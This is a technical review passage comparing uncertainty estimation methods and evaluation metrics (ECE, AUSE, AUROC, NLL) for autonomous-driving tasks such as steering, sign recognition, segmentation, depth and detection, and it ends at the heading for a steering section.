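# Why uncertainty estimation methods do not transfer uniformly across perception tasks in autonomous driving

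## The driving tasks, the two kinds of uncertainty and the methods

Autonomous vehicles use neural networks to predict, from camera images and laser scans, such things as which way to steer, what a sign means and how far away the next car is. Uncertainty estimation adds to each prediction a measure of how far the rest of the vehicle's software can rely on it. Ordinary networks do this poorly and often give wrong answers with high confidence. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) cite a fatal example from May 2016, when the perception software of an assisted driving system misidentified the white side of a trailer as bright sky and a person died. They argue that the system might have made a better decision if the software had assigned a high uncertainty to that prediction.

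Most uncertainty estimation methods come from general machine-learning research, where researchers first tested them on handwritten digits, small photographs or tables of house prices. Driving engineers later adopted them. However, the method that works best on one driving task may do poorly on another, and the tasks differ even in what the network has to output.

### Five tasks and their outputs

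In steering angle prediction, the network takes a camera image and outputs one number, the angle of the wheel. In traffic sign recognition, it takes a picture of a sign and outputs one label from a fixed list.

Semantic segmentation assigns a label, such as road, footpath, car or sky, to every pixel. CamVid, a set of road scenes that Kendall and Gal used, has 11 classes, and at their working size of 360 by 480 pixels a single image needs 172,800 labels. Depth estimation predicts a distance at every pixel. The network may work from a single camera image (monocular depth estimation), or it may fill the gaps in a sparse laser scan (depth completion).

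Object detection has the least regular output. The network draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and the number of boxes is not known in advance. Each box has a label and a set of coordinates, so one detection combines a choice among classes with several numerical estimates. An object that the network misses gets no box and therefore no uncertainty estimate.

Steering is a control task, while the other four are perception tasks. An end-to-end network maps an image directly to a steering command, whereas perception networks output sign classes, pixel labels, distances or bounding boxes, which separate planning software then uses. Surveys usually still compare steering with the perception tasks because researchers apply the same uncertainty methods to it.

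Classification predicts a label, and regression predicts a number. A classification network already outputs something that looks like a probability, but a regression network outputs only a number, so an engineer who wants an uncertainty estimate has to add one.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a distant figure on two wheels in heavy rain might be a cyclist or a motorcyclist, and training the network on a million more rainy scenes would not add detail to the blurred pixels in that image. *The Road to Safety* (2024), by researchers at Bosch Car Multimedia, lists the usual causes in driving as sensor noise, distance, objects that hide other objects, rain, fog, snow and a blocked sensor.

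Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the network has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. For example, a network trained only on images from European cities would have model uncertainty about a kangaroo, even in clear daylight, because its training set contained no kangaroos. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also include uncertainty from an unsuitable network architecture or a training procedure that settles on poor parameters.

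High data uncertainty is a reason for the car to slow down or stop. High model uncertainty may be one too, and engineers can also use it to choose which images to collect and label next.

To test the distinction between model and data uncertainty, Kendall and Gal trained depth networks on a quarter, half and all of Make3D, a dataset with 400 training photographs and laser-measured distances. The average model variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the data variance hardly changed (0.506, 0.521, 0.485). They then gave the network trained on all of Make3D photographs of indoor rooms from another dataset. Model variance rose to 4.87 but data variance fell slightly to 0.461, so a vehicle that measured only data uncertainty would have had no warning that the scene was unfamiliar.

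Kendall and Gal's general statement that data uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs fits their depth results better than their segmentation results. When the segmentation network was trained on all of CamVid, its average data uncertainty was 0.111 on CamVid's test images and 0.264 on the indoor rooms. Model uncertainty rose almost ninefold, so it was still a much better indicator of unfamiliar inputs.

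Researchers also disagree about how real the boundary between data and model uncertainty is. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability may count as data uncertainty under one choice of network and input features and as model uncertainty under another. For example, more images from the same camera may never settle whether a car is small and near or large and far, but a second camera might. The data uncertainty that a method reports is therefore the part that the model treats as irreducible.

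### Softmax confidence and variance heads

A classification network ends with one raw score per class, z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax function converts scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three traffic signs into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest probability is the softmax confidence. Many researchers prefer the entropy of the probabilities, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In segmentation, the calculation is done at each pixel. Both measures need only one run of the network and almost no extra computation.

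Softmax can represent ambiguity between classes, which is data uncertainty, but not ignorance. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 104, 101 and 100 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, and information about the overall amount of support is lost. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch a two-class network that assigns a probability of 1 to a point far outside the training data. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, slowly rotated a handwritten 1 and fed it to LeNet, a small image classifier. The network labelled it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high softmax probabilities for these wrong labels.

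For regression the counterpart is the variance head, an extra output that predicts the size of the network's own error. The network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where y is the true value. Nobody has to supply labels for the uncertainty. Suppose a distance prediction is off by 3 m. A stated variance of 1 then costs 4.5, a variance of 100 costs 2.35, and a variance of 9 costs only 1.6. The loss is lowest when the stated variance equals the squared error, so the head learns to output large values for the kinds of image on which the network tends to miss. In practice the network usually outputs log σ², which avoids division by zero.

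Dividing by σ² in the formula also reduces the influence of noisy training examples, and Kendall and Gal report accuracy gains of 1 to 3 per cent over networks without uncertainty modelling. They extended the idea to classification by placing a normal distribution over each raw score before the softmax. Like softmax, a variance head needs only one run of the network and captures only data uncertainty.

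*Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) compares an ordinary Gaussian head with a log-normal one because distances cannot be negative.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting. At each training step a random selection of the network's units outputs zero, which stops the network from leaning too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani left it on. They ran the same input through the network T times, each time with a different random selection of units switched off, and measured how the outputs varied:

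μ̄ = (1/T) Σ μ_t

model variance = (1/T) Σ (μ_t − μ̄)²

The justification for Monte Carlo dropout comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and a wider distribution means that the training data leave more uncertainty about the weights. Computing this distribution exactly is infeasible for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout fits a rough approximation to it, and that each random pattern of dropped units acts as one sample from that approximation. If the samples give similar predictions, the training data leave little uncertainty about the answer.

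On its own, Monte Carlo dropout captures model uncertainty. With a variance head, or with the class probabilities from each run, it also captures data uncertainty. It is convenient because a network already trained with dropout needs no change.

Monte Carlo dropout requires T runs of the network for each prediction. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the runs can happen in parallel, in which case they take no longer than one run. Kendall and Gal found the runs difficult to parallelise because of memory limits. Their segmentation and depth network, which had dropout in every layer, took 150 milliseconds to process one image on their graphics card. Taking 50 samples often made it fifty times slower, or 7.5 seconds per image. If only the last few layers contain dropout, the early layers need to run just once, which takes far less computation.

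### Deep ensembles and sub-ensembles

A deep ensemble replaces the random switching with several complete networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the recipe that most later work follows. The ensemble has M copies of the network, five by default. Each copy has a softmax or a variance head, starts from different random weights, and trains on the whole dataset in a different random order. The ensemble then averages the M predictions.

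They also tried bootstrapping, in which each member trains on its own random resample of the data, and found that it made results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more. In another test, on a simple curve with 20 training points, ensembles without variance heads, which relied only on disagreement between members, did worse than those with them.

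For regression, the ensemble's total variance has two parts:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

The left-hand term averages the members' predicted variances and estimates data uncertainty. The right-hand term measures how far the members' predictions lie from their mean and estimates model uncertainty. Kendall and Gal use the same sum for dropout, with T runs in place of M networks.

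Suppose three networks estimate the distance to the car ahead as 20, 22 and 24 m, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The combined prediction is their mean, 22 m. The data part of the variance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The predictions lie 2, 0 and 2 m from the mean, so the model part is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67, and the total variance is 4.67. The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 2.2 m. The network that predicted 20 m has a standard deviation of 1 m on its own, less than half as much. The estimate is rough with so few networks. Dividing by two instead of three, as statisticians usually do for a sample of three, would make the model part 4.

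Entropy can be used to make the same split for labels. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty, the average of the members' entropies is the data uncertainty, and the difference between the two is the model uncertainty, called mutual information in statistics. Suppose two networks must decide between "car" and "truck". If both output 50 per cent for each, all of the uncertainty is data uncertainty. If one is certain of "car" and the other of "truck", the average is again 50 per cent for each, but all of the uncertainty is model uncertainty.

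Training time, running time and memory all grow in proportion to M. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) states that five members already improve clearly on one, and that going beyond ten adds little. Separate networks work so well partly because they settle on quite different solutions when they start from different points. Gillis and Trappenberg associate the strongest uncertainty estimates with methods that combine several such solutions.

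Sub-ensembles save money by giving up some of that variety. Valdenegro-Toro (2019), in *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, divided a network into a trunk, which does most of the computing, and a head made up of the last layers. He trained the whole network once, froze the trunk, and then trained further heads from new random starts on the same data. An input passes through the trunk once and through each short head in turn:

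f(x) = (1/N) Σ K_i(T(x))

T is the trunk, K_i are the heads and N is the number of heads. The saving depends heavily on the architecture. The number of arithmetic operations fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 with one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and by a factor of 5 to 15 with another on SVHN, a collection of images of house numbers.

Sub-ensembles save computation but are worse than full ensembles at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained networks on house numbers, tested them on a mixture of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, and measured how often a random photograph got a higher uncertainty than a random house number. The figure was 98.6 per cent for a full ensemble of five, 95.7 per cent for a sub-ensemble of five, and 97.3 per cent for a sub-ensemble with 15 heads. All the heads depend on the same frozen trunk, and over ten repetitions a poor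 trunk coincided with a poor sub-ensemble.

### Mixture density networks

A variance head describes the answer with a single bell curve, which suits a distance better than it suits some steering decisions. When a slow car blocks the lane and both sides are open, a driver may reasonably pass on the left or on the right. The average of the two is a collision. A mixture density network outputs several weighted bell curves, so it can represent both options:

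p(y|x) = Σ_k π_k N(y; μ_k, σ_k²)

Each of the K curves has a weight π_k, a mean μ_k and a variance σ_k², and N stands for the bell curve. The network produces all the weights, means and variances in one run. To choose an action, it can take the mean of the curve with the largest weight.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017) split the mixture's variance much like an ensemble's. They treated the weighted average of the curves' variances as data uncertainty and the spread between the curves' means as model uncertainty. Their driving controller switched to cautious, rule-based behaviour whenever this spread was high. On traffic data from US Highway 101, it was safer than the methods they compared it with.

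Choi and colleagues' reading of the spread is hard to reconcile with their own overtaking example. Suppose the two curves are centred at 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right, with equal weights and a variance of 1 each. The average variance is 1 and the spread between the means is 100, so the formula attributes nearly all the uncertainty to the model. But more training data would only confirm that drivers go both ways, and Choi and colleagues describe several valid steering angles as a case of high data uncertainty and low model uncertainty. The spread may well grow where training data are missing, as their experiments suggest, but it also grows where several steering angles are valid, and the two causes cannot be distinguished from the spread alone.

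### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning tries to get both kinds of uncertainty out of one run by restoring what softmax throws away, the total amount of support. In the version by Sensoy and colleagues, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes. From these amounts follow

S = Σ (e_k + 1), p_k = (e_k + 1) / S, u = K / S

where p_k is the expected probability of class k and u is the uncertainty. In mathematical terms the values e_k + 1 are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With ten classes and no evidence at all, S is 10, every class has a probability of 0.1 and u is 1. With 40 units of evidence for one class, S is 50, that class has a probability of 0.82 and u drops to 0.2.

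Splitting the 40 units of evidence equally between two classes gives each a probability of 0.42 and leaves u at 0.2. There is plenty of evidence, but it conflicts. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) associates conflicting evidence with data uncertainty and scarce evidence with model uncertainty. Training has to prevent the network from producing unfounded evidence, so Sensoy and colleagues added a penalty that pushes misleading evidence towards zero.

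Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the method to numbers. Their network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which it turns into

prediction = γ, data variance = β / (α − 1), model variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

One can read ν as the number of imaginary observations behind the prediction. The values γ = 22, ν = 0.75, α = 3 and β = 4 reproduce the three-network example above, with a prediction of 22 m, a data part of 2 and a model part of 2.67. The loss includes a penalty that multiplies each prediction's error by the amount of evidence the network assigns to that prediction. An engineer has to set the penalty's weight by hand. The network is overconfident if the weight is zero, and too high a weight inflates the uncertainty. On small regression problems, one prediction took about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with roughly 3 milliseconds for dropout or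 an ensemble with five samples.

One weakness of these formulas is that the model variance is the data variance divided by ν, so the two are not independent measurements. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) repeats the depth experiment by Amini and colleagues on more than 27,000 indoor images, but calculates the model uncertainty differently. The width of the predicted distribution, which nominally describes data uncertainty, proved a workable stand-in for model uncertainty. This width tends to be far too large where the network lacks knowledge, but with data this complex, the paper could only speculate about why the stand-in works. The method may therefore give warnings at the right moments without measuring what its name implies.

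### Test-time augmentation

The last method alters the input and leaves the network unchanged. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies it to brain scans, but the same procedure also works on road scenes. The method makes N copies of an image, each with a random flip, rotation, change of scale or added noise, and runs the network on every copy. It then reverses any flip, rotation or scaling in each output and compares the outputs pixel by pixel. If the network labels a pixel "car" in 15 of 20 copies and "truck" in the other 5, the entropy of the votes is 0.56, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two labels.

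Wang and colleagues treat the result as data uncertainty because the altered copies imitate other ways the scanner might have captured the same scene. They also combine the method with dropout to cover both kinds of uncertainty. The method needs N runs and no retraining. In driving, the alterations have to suit the task. A mirrored street is still a street, but mirroring a "turn left" sign changes its meaning, and mirroring a steering scene reverses the correct steering angle.

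The table sets the methods side by side.

| Method | Uncertainty it can capture | Network runs per input |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Data | 1 |
| Variance head | Data | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Model; also data if each run outputs a variance or class probabilities | T, for example 50 |
| Deep ensemble | Both | M, usually 5 |
| Sub-ensemble | Both, with less variety among members | 1 run of the trunk and N of the short heads |
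| Mixture density network | Data; its reading of model uncertainty is doubtful | 1 |
| Evidential deep learning | Both in principle; the two parts are linked | 1 |
| Test-time augmentation | Data | N |

Conformal prediction is applied on top of these methods. It uses held-out data to turn any uncertainty score into a set or interval with a stated coverage rate.

### A survey that raised the question

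*A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) compares most of these methods for use in autonomous vehicles. It collects published results and rates each method on computing load, memory use, the changes it requires in the network, and calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the prediction is right. It then covers the tasks one by one.

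For traffic signs, deep ensembles had the best calibration in a benchmark by Henne and colleagues, with Monte Carlo dropout close behind. For segmentation and depth completion, ensembles beat the dropout variants on both performance and calibration, but the results for these two tasks come from a single study, *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019).

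For steering, by contrast, calibration plots by Hubschneider and colleagues showed dropout doing better than mixture density networks and bootstrap ensembles, both of which were overconfident. Arnez and colleagues list deep ensembles among the methods researchers had tried on steering, but they do not mention where deep ensembles ranked when they discuss the plots.

They report no ensembles for object detection. The work they cite, by Feng and colleagues, is about detecting boxes in laser scans. Feng's group first combined dropout with a data-uncertainty output, but dropout required a lot of computation. The group later modelled data uncertainty alone, which improved detection and took less computation. The uncertainty estimates for both the labels and the box coordinates were poorly calibrated until the group corrected them.

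Arnez and colleagues conclude from this record that deep ensembles have become "a gold-standard for uncertainty quantification in many AV tasks" because of the quality of their estimates and their robustness on inputs unlike the training data. They add that ensembles could need too much computation and memory for vehicles with limited hardware or tight time limits, and they recommend more research on methods that need only a single run.

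The conclusion is broader than the evidence for it. Ensembles win outright on three of the five tasks, and one of those wins is narrow. Dropout is the reported winner on steering, but that comparison does not rank the supposed gold standard, and no methods are compared on detection. The survey's main table also gives each method a single calibration rating for all tasks, so it cannot show whether a method's quality depends on the task. Dropout is rated "fair" for both steering, where it led, and signs, where it nearly tied for first.

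Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard in 2026, although they rank some single-run methods, which take little compute and measure how far an input lies from the training data, among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their survey centres on classification, however, so its ranking may not hold for steering angles, distances or box coordinates.

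## What it means for one method to be better than another

An engineer can measure a sign classifier's accuracy by comparing its labels with the correct ones, but there are no correct uncertainty values to compare against. A dataset records that a sign shows a speed limit of 50, not that a network should have been 83 per cent sure of it. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models, explains that researchers usually assume uncertainty should be high for wrong answers and low for right ones, and test how well a method fits that assumption. They have several ways of testing this, which can give different results about which method is better.

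### Calibration

If a well-calibrated classifier labels 100 signs with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of the labels are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. It groups predictions into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. A low ECE matters most when later software uses the probabilities in calculations, for example to decide whether a small chance of a pedestrian justifies braking. However, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, ECE depends on how the researcher chooses the bins. It also does not show whether the less confident predictions are the wrong ones.

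A predicted distance or steering angle is almost never exactly right, so calibration for regression is defined using intervals around the predictions. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* introduced the regression counterpart of ECE, the area under the calibration error curve (AUCE), and *Sources of Uncertainty in 3D Scene Reconstruction* (2024) describes how to calculate it. For each of 100 values of p between 0 and 1, every prediction is given an interval that should contain the true value with probability p, and p̂ is the share of intervals that do. AUCE is the area under the curve of |p − p̂| against p.

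If a depth network's errors are normally distributed but its predicted standard deviations are half the true size, its 68 per cent intervals contain only 38 per cent of the true distances. This is a gap of 0.30 at that point on the calibration curve.

*Bayesian Deep Basis Fitting for Depth Completion with Uncertainty* (2021) notes that ECE and AUCE both have trivial solutions with perfect scores. For example, a depth network could assign every pixel the spread of errors observed over the whole dataset. Its intervals would have the right coverage on average but would be equally wide for a nearby wall and a distant cyclist in the rain.

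### Ranking

Sometimes only the order of the uncertainties matters, for instance when software discards the least certain tenth of the pixels in a depth map. For regression, the usual measure of order is the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). As *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) describes, the researcher removes the prediction with the highest uncertainty, calculates the mean absolute error of the rest, and repeats this until no predictions are left. These errors form a curve. Removing predictions in order of their true error, largest first, gives the best possible curve, called the oracle. The sparsification error is the difference between the two curves, and AUSE is the area between them. Its lowest value is zero, and it has no clear upper limit.

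Four distance predictions with errors of 1, 2, 3 and 6 m have a mean error of 3 m. The oracle removes the 6 m error first, and the mean falls to 2 m. If a method assigns its highest uncertainty to the 3 m error instead, the mean of the rest stays at 3 m, so the sparsification error at this step is 1 m. Multiplying all of the method's uncertainties by 100 would not change this result. AUSE therefore does not measure whether the uncertainties are far too large or too small, which is why *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* pairs it with a measure of calibration.

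When each prediction is either right or wrong, researchers measure how well a method ranks predictions by uncertainty using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores about 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, not their size. It is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a network with fifty obvious errors can score higher than one with five subtle errors.

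AUROC can also measure how well a method separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, rather than wrong predictions from right ones. Valdenegro-Toro's figure of 98.6 per cent for a deep ensemble is an AUROC of this kind. But finding unfamiliar inputs differs from finding errors, because a network may label an unfamiliar foggy scene correctly and a clear, familiar one wrongly. The score also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researcher picks, since house numbers and photographs of animals are easier to tell apart than two breeds of dog.

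Some parts of the field rely mainly on ranking measures. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) surveys 159 papers on uncertainty in language models. Of these, 146 judge uncertainty by whether answers are correct, and 81 of those 146 report only ranking measures.

### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two further measures apply directly to the predicted probabilities. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true label. For a network with a variance head, the NLL is the training loss L from the previous section plus a constant. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the true label and 0 for every other label. Lower values are better for both.

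NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. They reward both calibration and sharpness, which means confident predictions where confidence is justified. But they combine accuracy and uncertainty in one number, so a more accurate network can score better despite poorer uncertainty estimates. NLL is also very sensitive to confident mistakes. It is 4.6 when the true label is given a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 when the probability is 0.0001, whereas the Brier score is nearly the same in both cases.

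Proper scores do not always agree either. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) cites several studies in which NLL and the continuous ranked probability score, another proper score for regression, ranked methods inconsistently across datasets. It adds that earlier work had not traced this inconsistency to chance variation in limited test data.

### Ten predictions, two methods

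A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. A classifier gets eight of ten predictions right. Method A gives a confidence of 0.99 to each right prediction and 0.95 to each wrong one. Method B gives 0.8 to all ten.

With ten equal bins, all of method A's predictions fall into the top one. Their average confidence is (8 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.95)/10 = 0.982 and their accuracy is 0.8, so the ECE is 0.182. Narrower bins that separate 0.99 from 0.95 would raise it to 0.198. Method B's confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. The table includes the other measures, with the Brier score and NLL computed on whether each prediction is right.

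| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.182 | 0 | B |
| AUROC for finding errors | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Brier score | 0.181 | 0.160 | B |
| NLL | 0.607 | 0.500 | B |

Method B scores better than Method A on three of the four measures, but it does not help decide which predictions to check. Method A puts both of its errors at the top of the list to check. Those two errors account for almost 99 per cent of its total NLL.

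Method A is also easier to repair. With enough held-out data, an engineer could learn that a confidence of 0.95 from this classifier means "probably wrong" and correct the numbers. This kind of correction cannot fix method B, which gives the same number to right and wrong predictions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* states the general rule that a constant score equal to the accuracy has an ECE of zero but is useless for ranking, and that a score can rank almost perfectly and still be miscalibrated.

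Wolf, Balaji and colleagues (2024) examined this problem with autonomous driving in mind in *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures*. They found inconsistencies in ECE, AUSE and two related measures, and concluded that current methods cannot identify one correct calibration for the official approval of safety-critical functions.

### One task, several purposes

Differences between measures would matter little if the same method usually performed best on all of them. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether this happens on a single task, classifying photographs. They reimplemented 19 methods and ran 18 of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, leaving out one that had memory and stability problems at that scale. Every method used the same pretrained network, ResNet-50, and they repeated each method's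 best settings with five random seeds. Where a method outputs many sets of probabilities, as an ensemble does, they tried up to 14 formulas for reducing them to one uncertainty score and kept the best.

The best method depended on the purpose. To test how well methods detect unfamiliar inputs, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs with slightly corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, did best, but it was the only method trained on corruptions of that strength. At the next level of corruption, deep ensembles and a type of sub-ensemble did better, and at the two strongest levels the Mahalanobis method did worse than an ordinary network.

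Evidential methods were clearly best at assigning higher uncertainty to the network's errors than to its correct predictions, while most other methods stayed within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network. But evidential networks were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared in selective prediction, where the network gives no output for its most uncertain inputs and is scored on its accuracy on the rest.

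Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by one number fitted on held-out data. It was among the strong methods for calibration, but it was no better than the ordinary network at ranking errors.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether any method separates data uncertainty from model uncertainty. On ImageNet, the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods to which the usual entropy formula applies. (A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates put the images in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.) An image with a high estimate of one kind nearly always had a high estimate of the other, and the researchers concluded that no method separated the two in practice.

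Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that a high correlation is not necessarily a failure. If a network makes most of its errors on ambiguous images, the true uncertainties are correlated too, and good estimates should reflect this. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and estimated that the unavoidable correlation was at most 0.45, but they calculated that figure from the networks' own estimates of model uncertainty, so it is not an independent check.

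They also found that estimates of data uncertainty nearly always detected corrupted images better than estimates of model uncertainty did, even though model uncertainty is supposed to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Kendall and Gal found the opposite when they showed images of indoor rooms to a network trained on road scenes. The labels "data uncertainty" and "model uncertainty" are therefore a poor guide to which estimate will work, at least when the unfamiliar images are altered versions of familiar ones.

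Results also changed with the dataset. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the benchmark on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and compared the methods' rankings with those on ImageNet for 13 measures. The rank correlation between the two datasets was 0.5 or lower on nine of them. It was 0.61 for ECE, 0.37 for detecting unfamiliar inputs and only 0.08 for agreement with the uncertainty of human labellers. The best method also differed on nine of the 13 measures. Some of this instability is probably chance, since methods with nearly equal scores can change order, and the experiments on the two datasets used different network architectures. Even so, ranking best on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a method will rank best on ImageNet, and weaker evidence that it will do so in driving.

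On CIFAR-10, the uncertainties got worse at ranking errors as corruption lowered accuracy, but on ImageNet they ranked errors almost as well even when heavy corruption had cut accuracy to below 25 per cent.

### The probly benchmark

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer and broader comparison. It tests 23 methods on ImageNet and a similar number on CIFAR-10, for selective prediction and for detecting unknown inputs. It also tests active learning, in which a method picks the unlabelled examples for people to label next. The table shows some of the results. The first column gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs that the network declines. The next two columns give the AUROC for unknown images that resemble ImageNet classes ("near") and for ones that do not ("far"). The last two columns show average accuracy over the rounds of active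 learning when model uncertainty guides the choice. The ordinary network has no estimate of model uncertainty, so it picks examples for which its top two classes are close.

| Method | Selective prediction | Near unknowns | Far unknowns | Active learning, CIFAR-10 | Active learning, OpenML 156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.655 |
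| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.808 | 0.847 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.622 | 0.606 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.837 | 0.837 |

The credal wrapper turns the predictions of an ensemble into a range of probabilities for each class. It beat the deep ensemble at detecting unknown images but not at selective prediction. Hofman and colleagues conclude that "no universal ranking can be established" because the three purposes depend on different parts of an uncertainty estimate. They recommend deep ensembles, which they describe as consistently among the best, for anyone who needs one method for all three.

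That recommendation holds better for images than for other data. Deep ensembles ranked first in selective prediction on ImageNet and in active learning on CIFAR-10, although Hofman and colleagues attribute most of the CIFAR-10 result to more accurate predictions. On OpenML 156, a synthetic dataset of numerical tables, the deep ensemble averaged 0.783, while an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples reached 0.875. Using total uncertainty raised the ensemble to 0.857, still below random choice. Total uncertainty generally did at least as well as model uncertainty, which also weakens the common advice to collect new training images where model uncertainty is high.

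The formula for the uncertainty score can matter as much as the method. Hofman and colleagues kept the trained networks fixed and replaced the entropy-based measure of model uncertainty with one based on the most likely class. For dropout networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers fell from 0.898 to 0.633. The replacement measure is exactly zero whenever all the dropout runs agree on the most likely class, which they usually do. Performance on selective prediction hardly changed.

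The choice of formula may also explain a puzzling result for sub-ensembles. On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues' sub-ensemble did well at selective prediction (0.994) but no better than guessing at detecting unknown images (AUROC of about 0.50). Mucsányi and colleagues had found a sub-ensemble to be the best of the ensemble-like methods at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs, but they had chosen the best formula for each method. When they used the standard measure of disagreement, their sub-ensemble did only about as well as an ordinary network. The heads of a sub-ensemble share a trunk and rarely disagree, so disagreement is a poor measure of their uncertainty.

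### Why no single score can win everywhere

Better methods might be expected to end these conflicts. Paplhám and colleagues show mathematically that they would not, because each purpose has a different ideal score. For selective prediction, the ideal score is the total expected error, which includes both data and model uncertainty. For detecting unknown inputs, it is the ratio

s(x) = p_unknown(x) / p_known(x)

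where p_unknown and p_known describe how likely the input x is among unknown and familiar inputs. This ratio does not depend on the network's predictions at all. A third purpose is to find the inputs on which the network does worse than the best possible predictor. Paplhám and colleagues call this excess error the regret, and the ideal score for finding it is model uncertainty alone.

Selective prediction and the detection of unknown inputs can conflict in dense fog. Suppose a network has trained on thousands of foggy scenes and has learned all it can from them. A perfect score for selective prediction would reject many of these scenes because their labels remain hard to guess, whereas a perfect detector of unknown inputs would accept them all because the network has trained on fog.

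Paplhám and colleagues then compared 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, which let them estimate the regret directly. Some methods ranked at the top for one purpose and at the bottom for another. The ranking for each purpose stayed stable when the researchers changed the random seed, so chance does not explain these differences.

The best method can thus change with the measure even when the task stays the same, which complicates comparisons between driving tasks. If dropout leads in a steering study and ensembles lead in a segmentation study, the cause may be the task, or it may be that one study used a measure of calibration and the other a measure of ranking. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend reporting several measures, including some under distribution shift, because good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour in new conditions. They also advise comparing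 methods that use the same amount of computation, where possible, since ensembles owe much of their apparent advantage to training several networks. Driving studies also use measures that apply to only one task, such as remaining error and remaining accuracy rates for traffic signs, absolute or relative distance error for depth, and probability-based detection quality for objects.

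## Steering angle prediction

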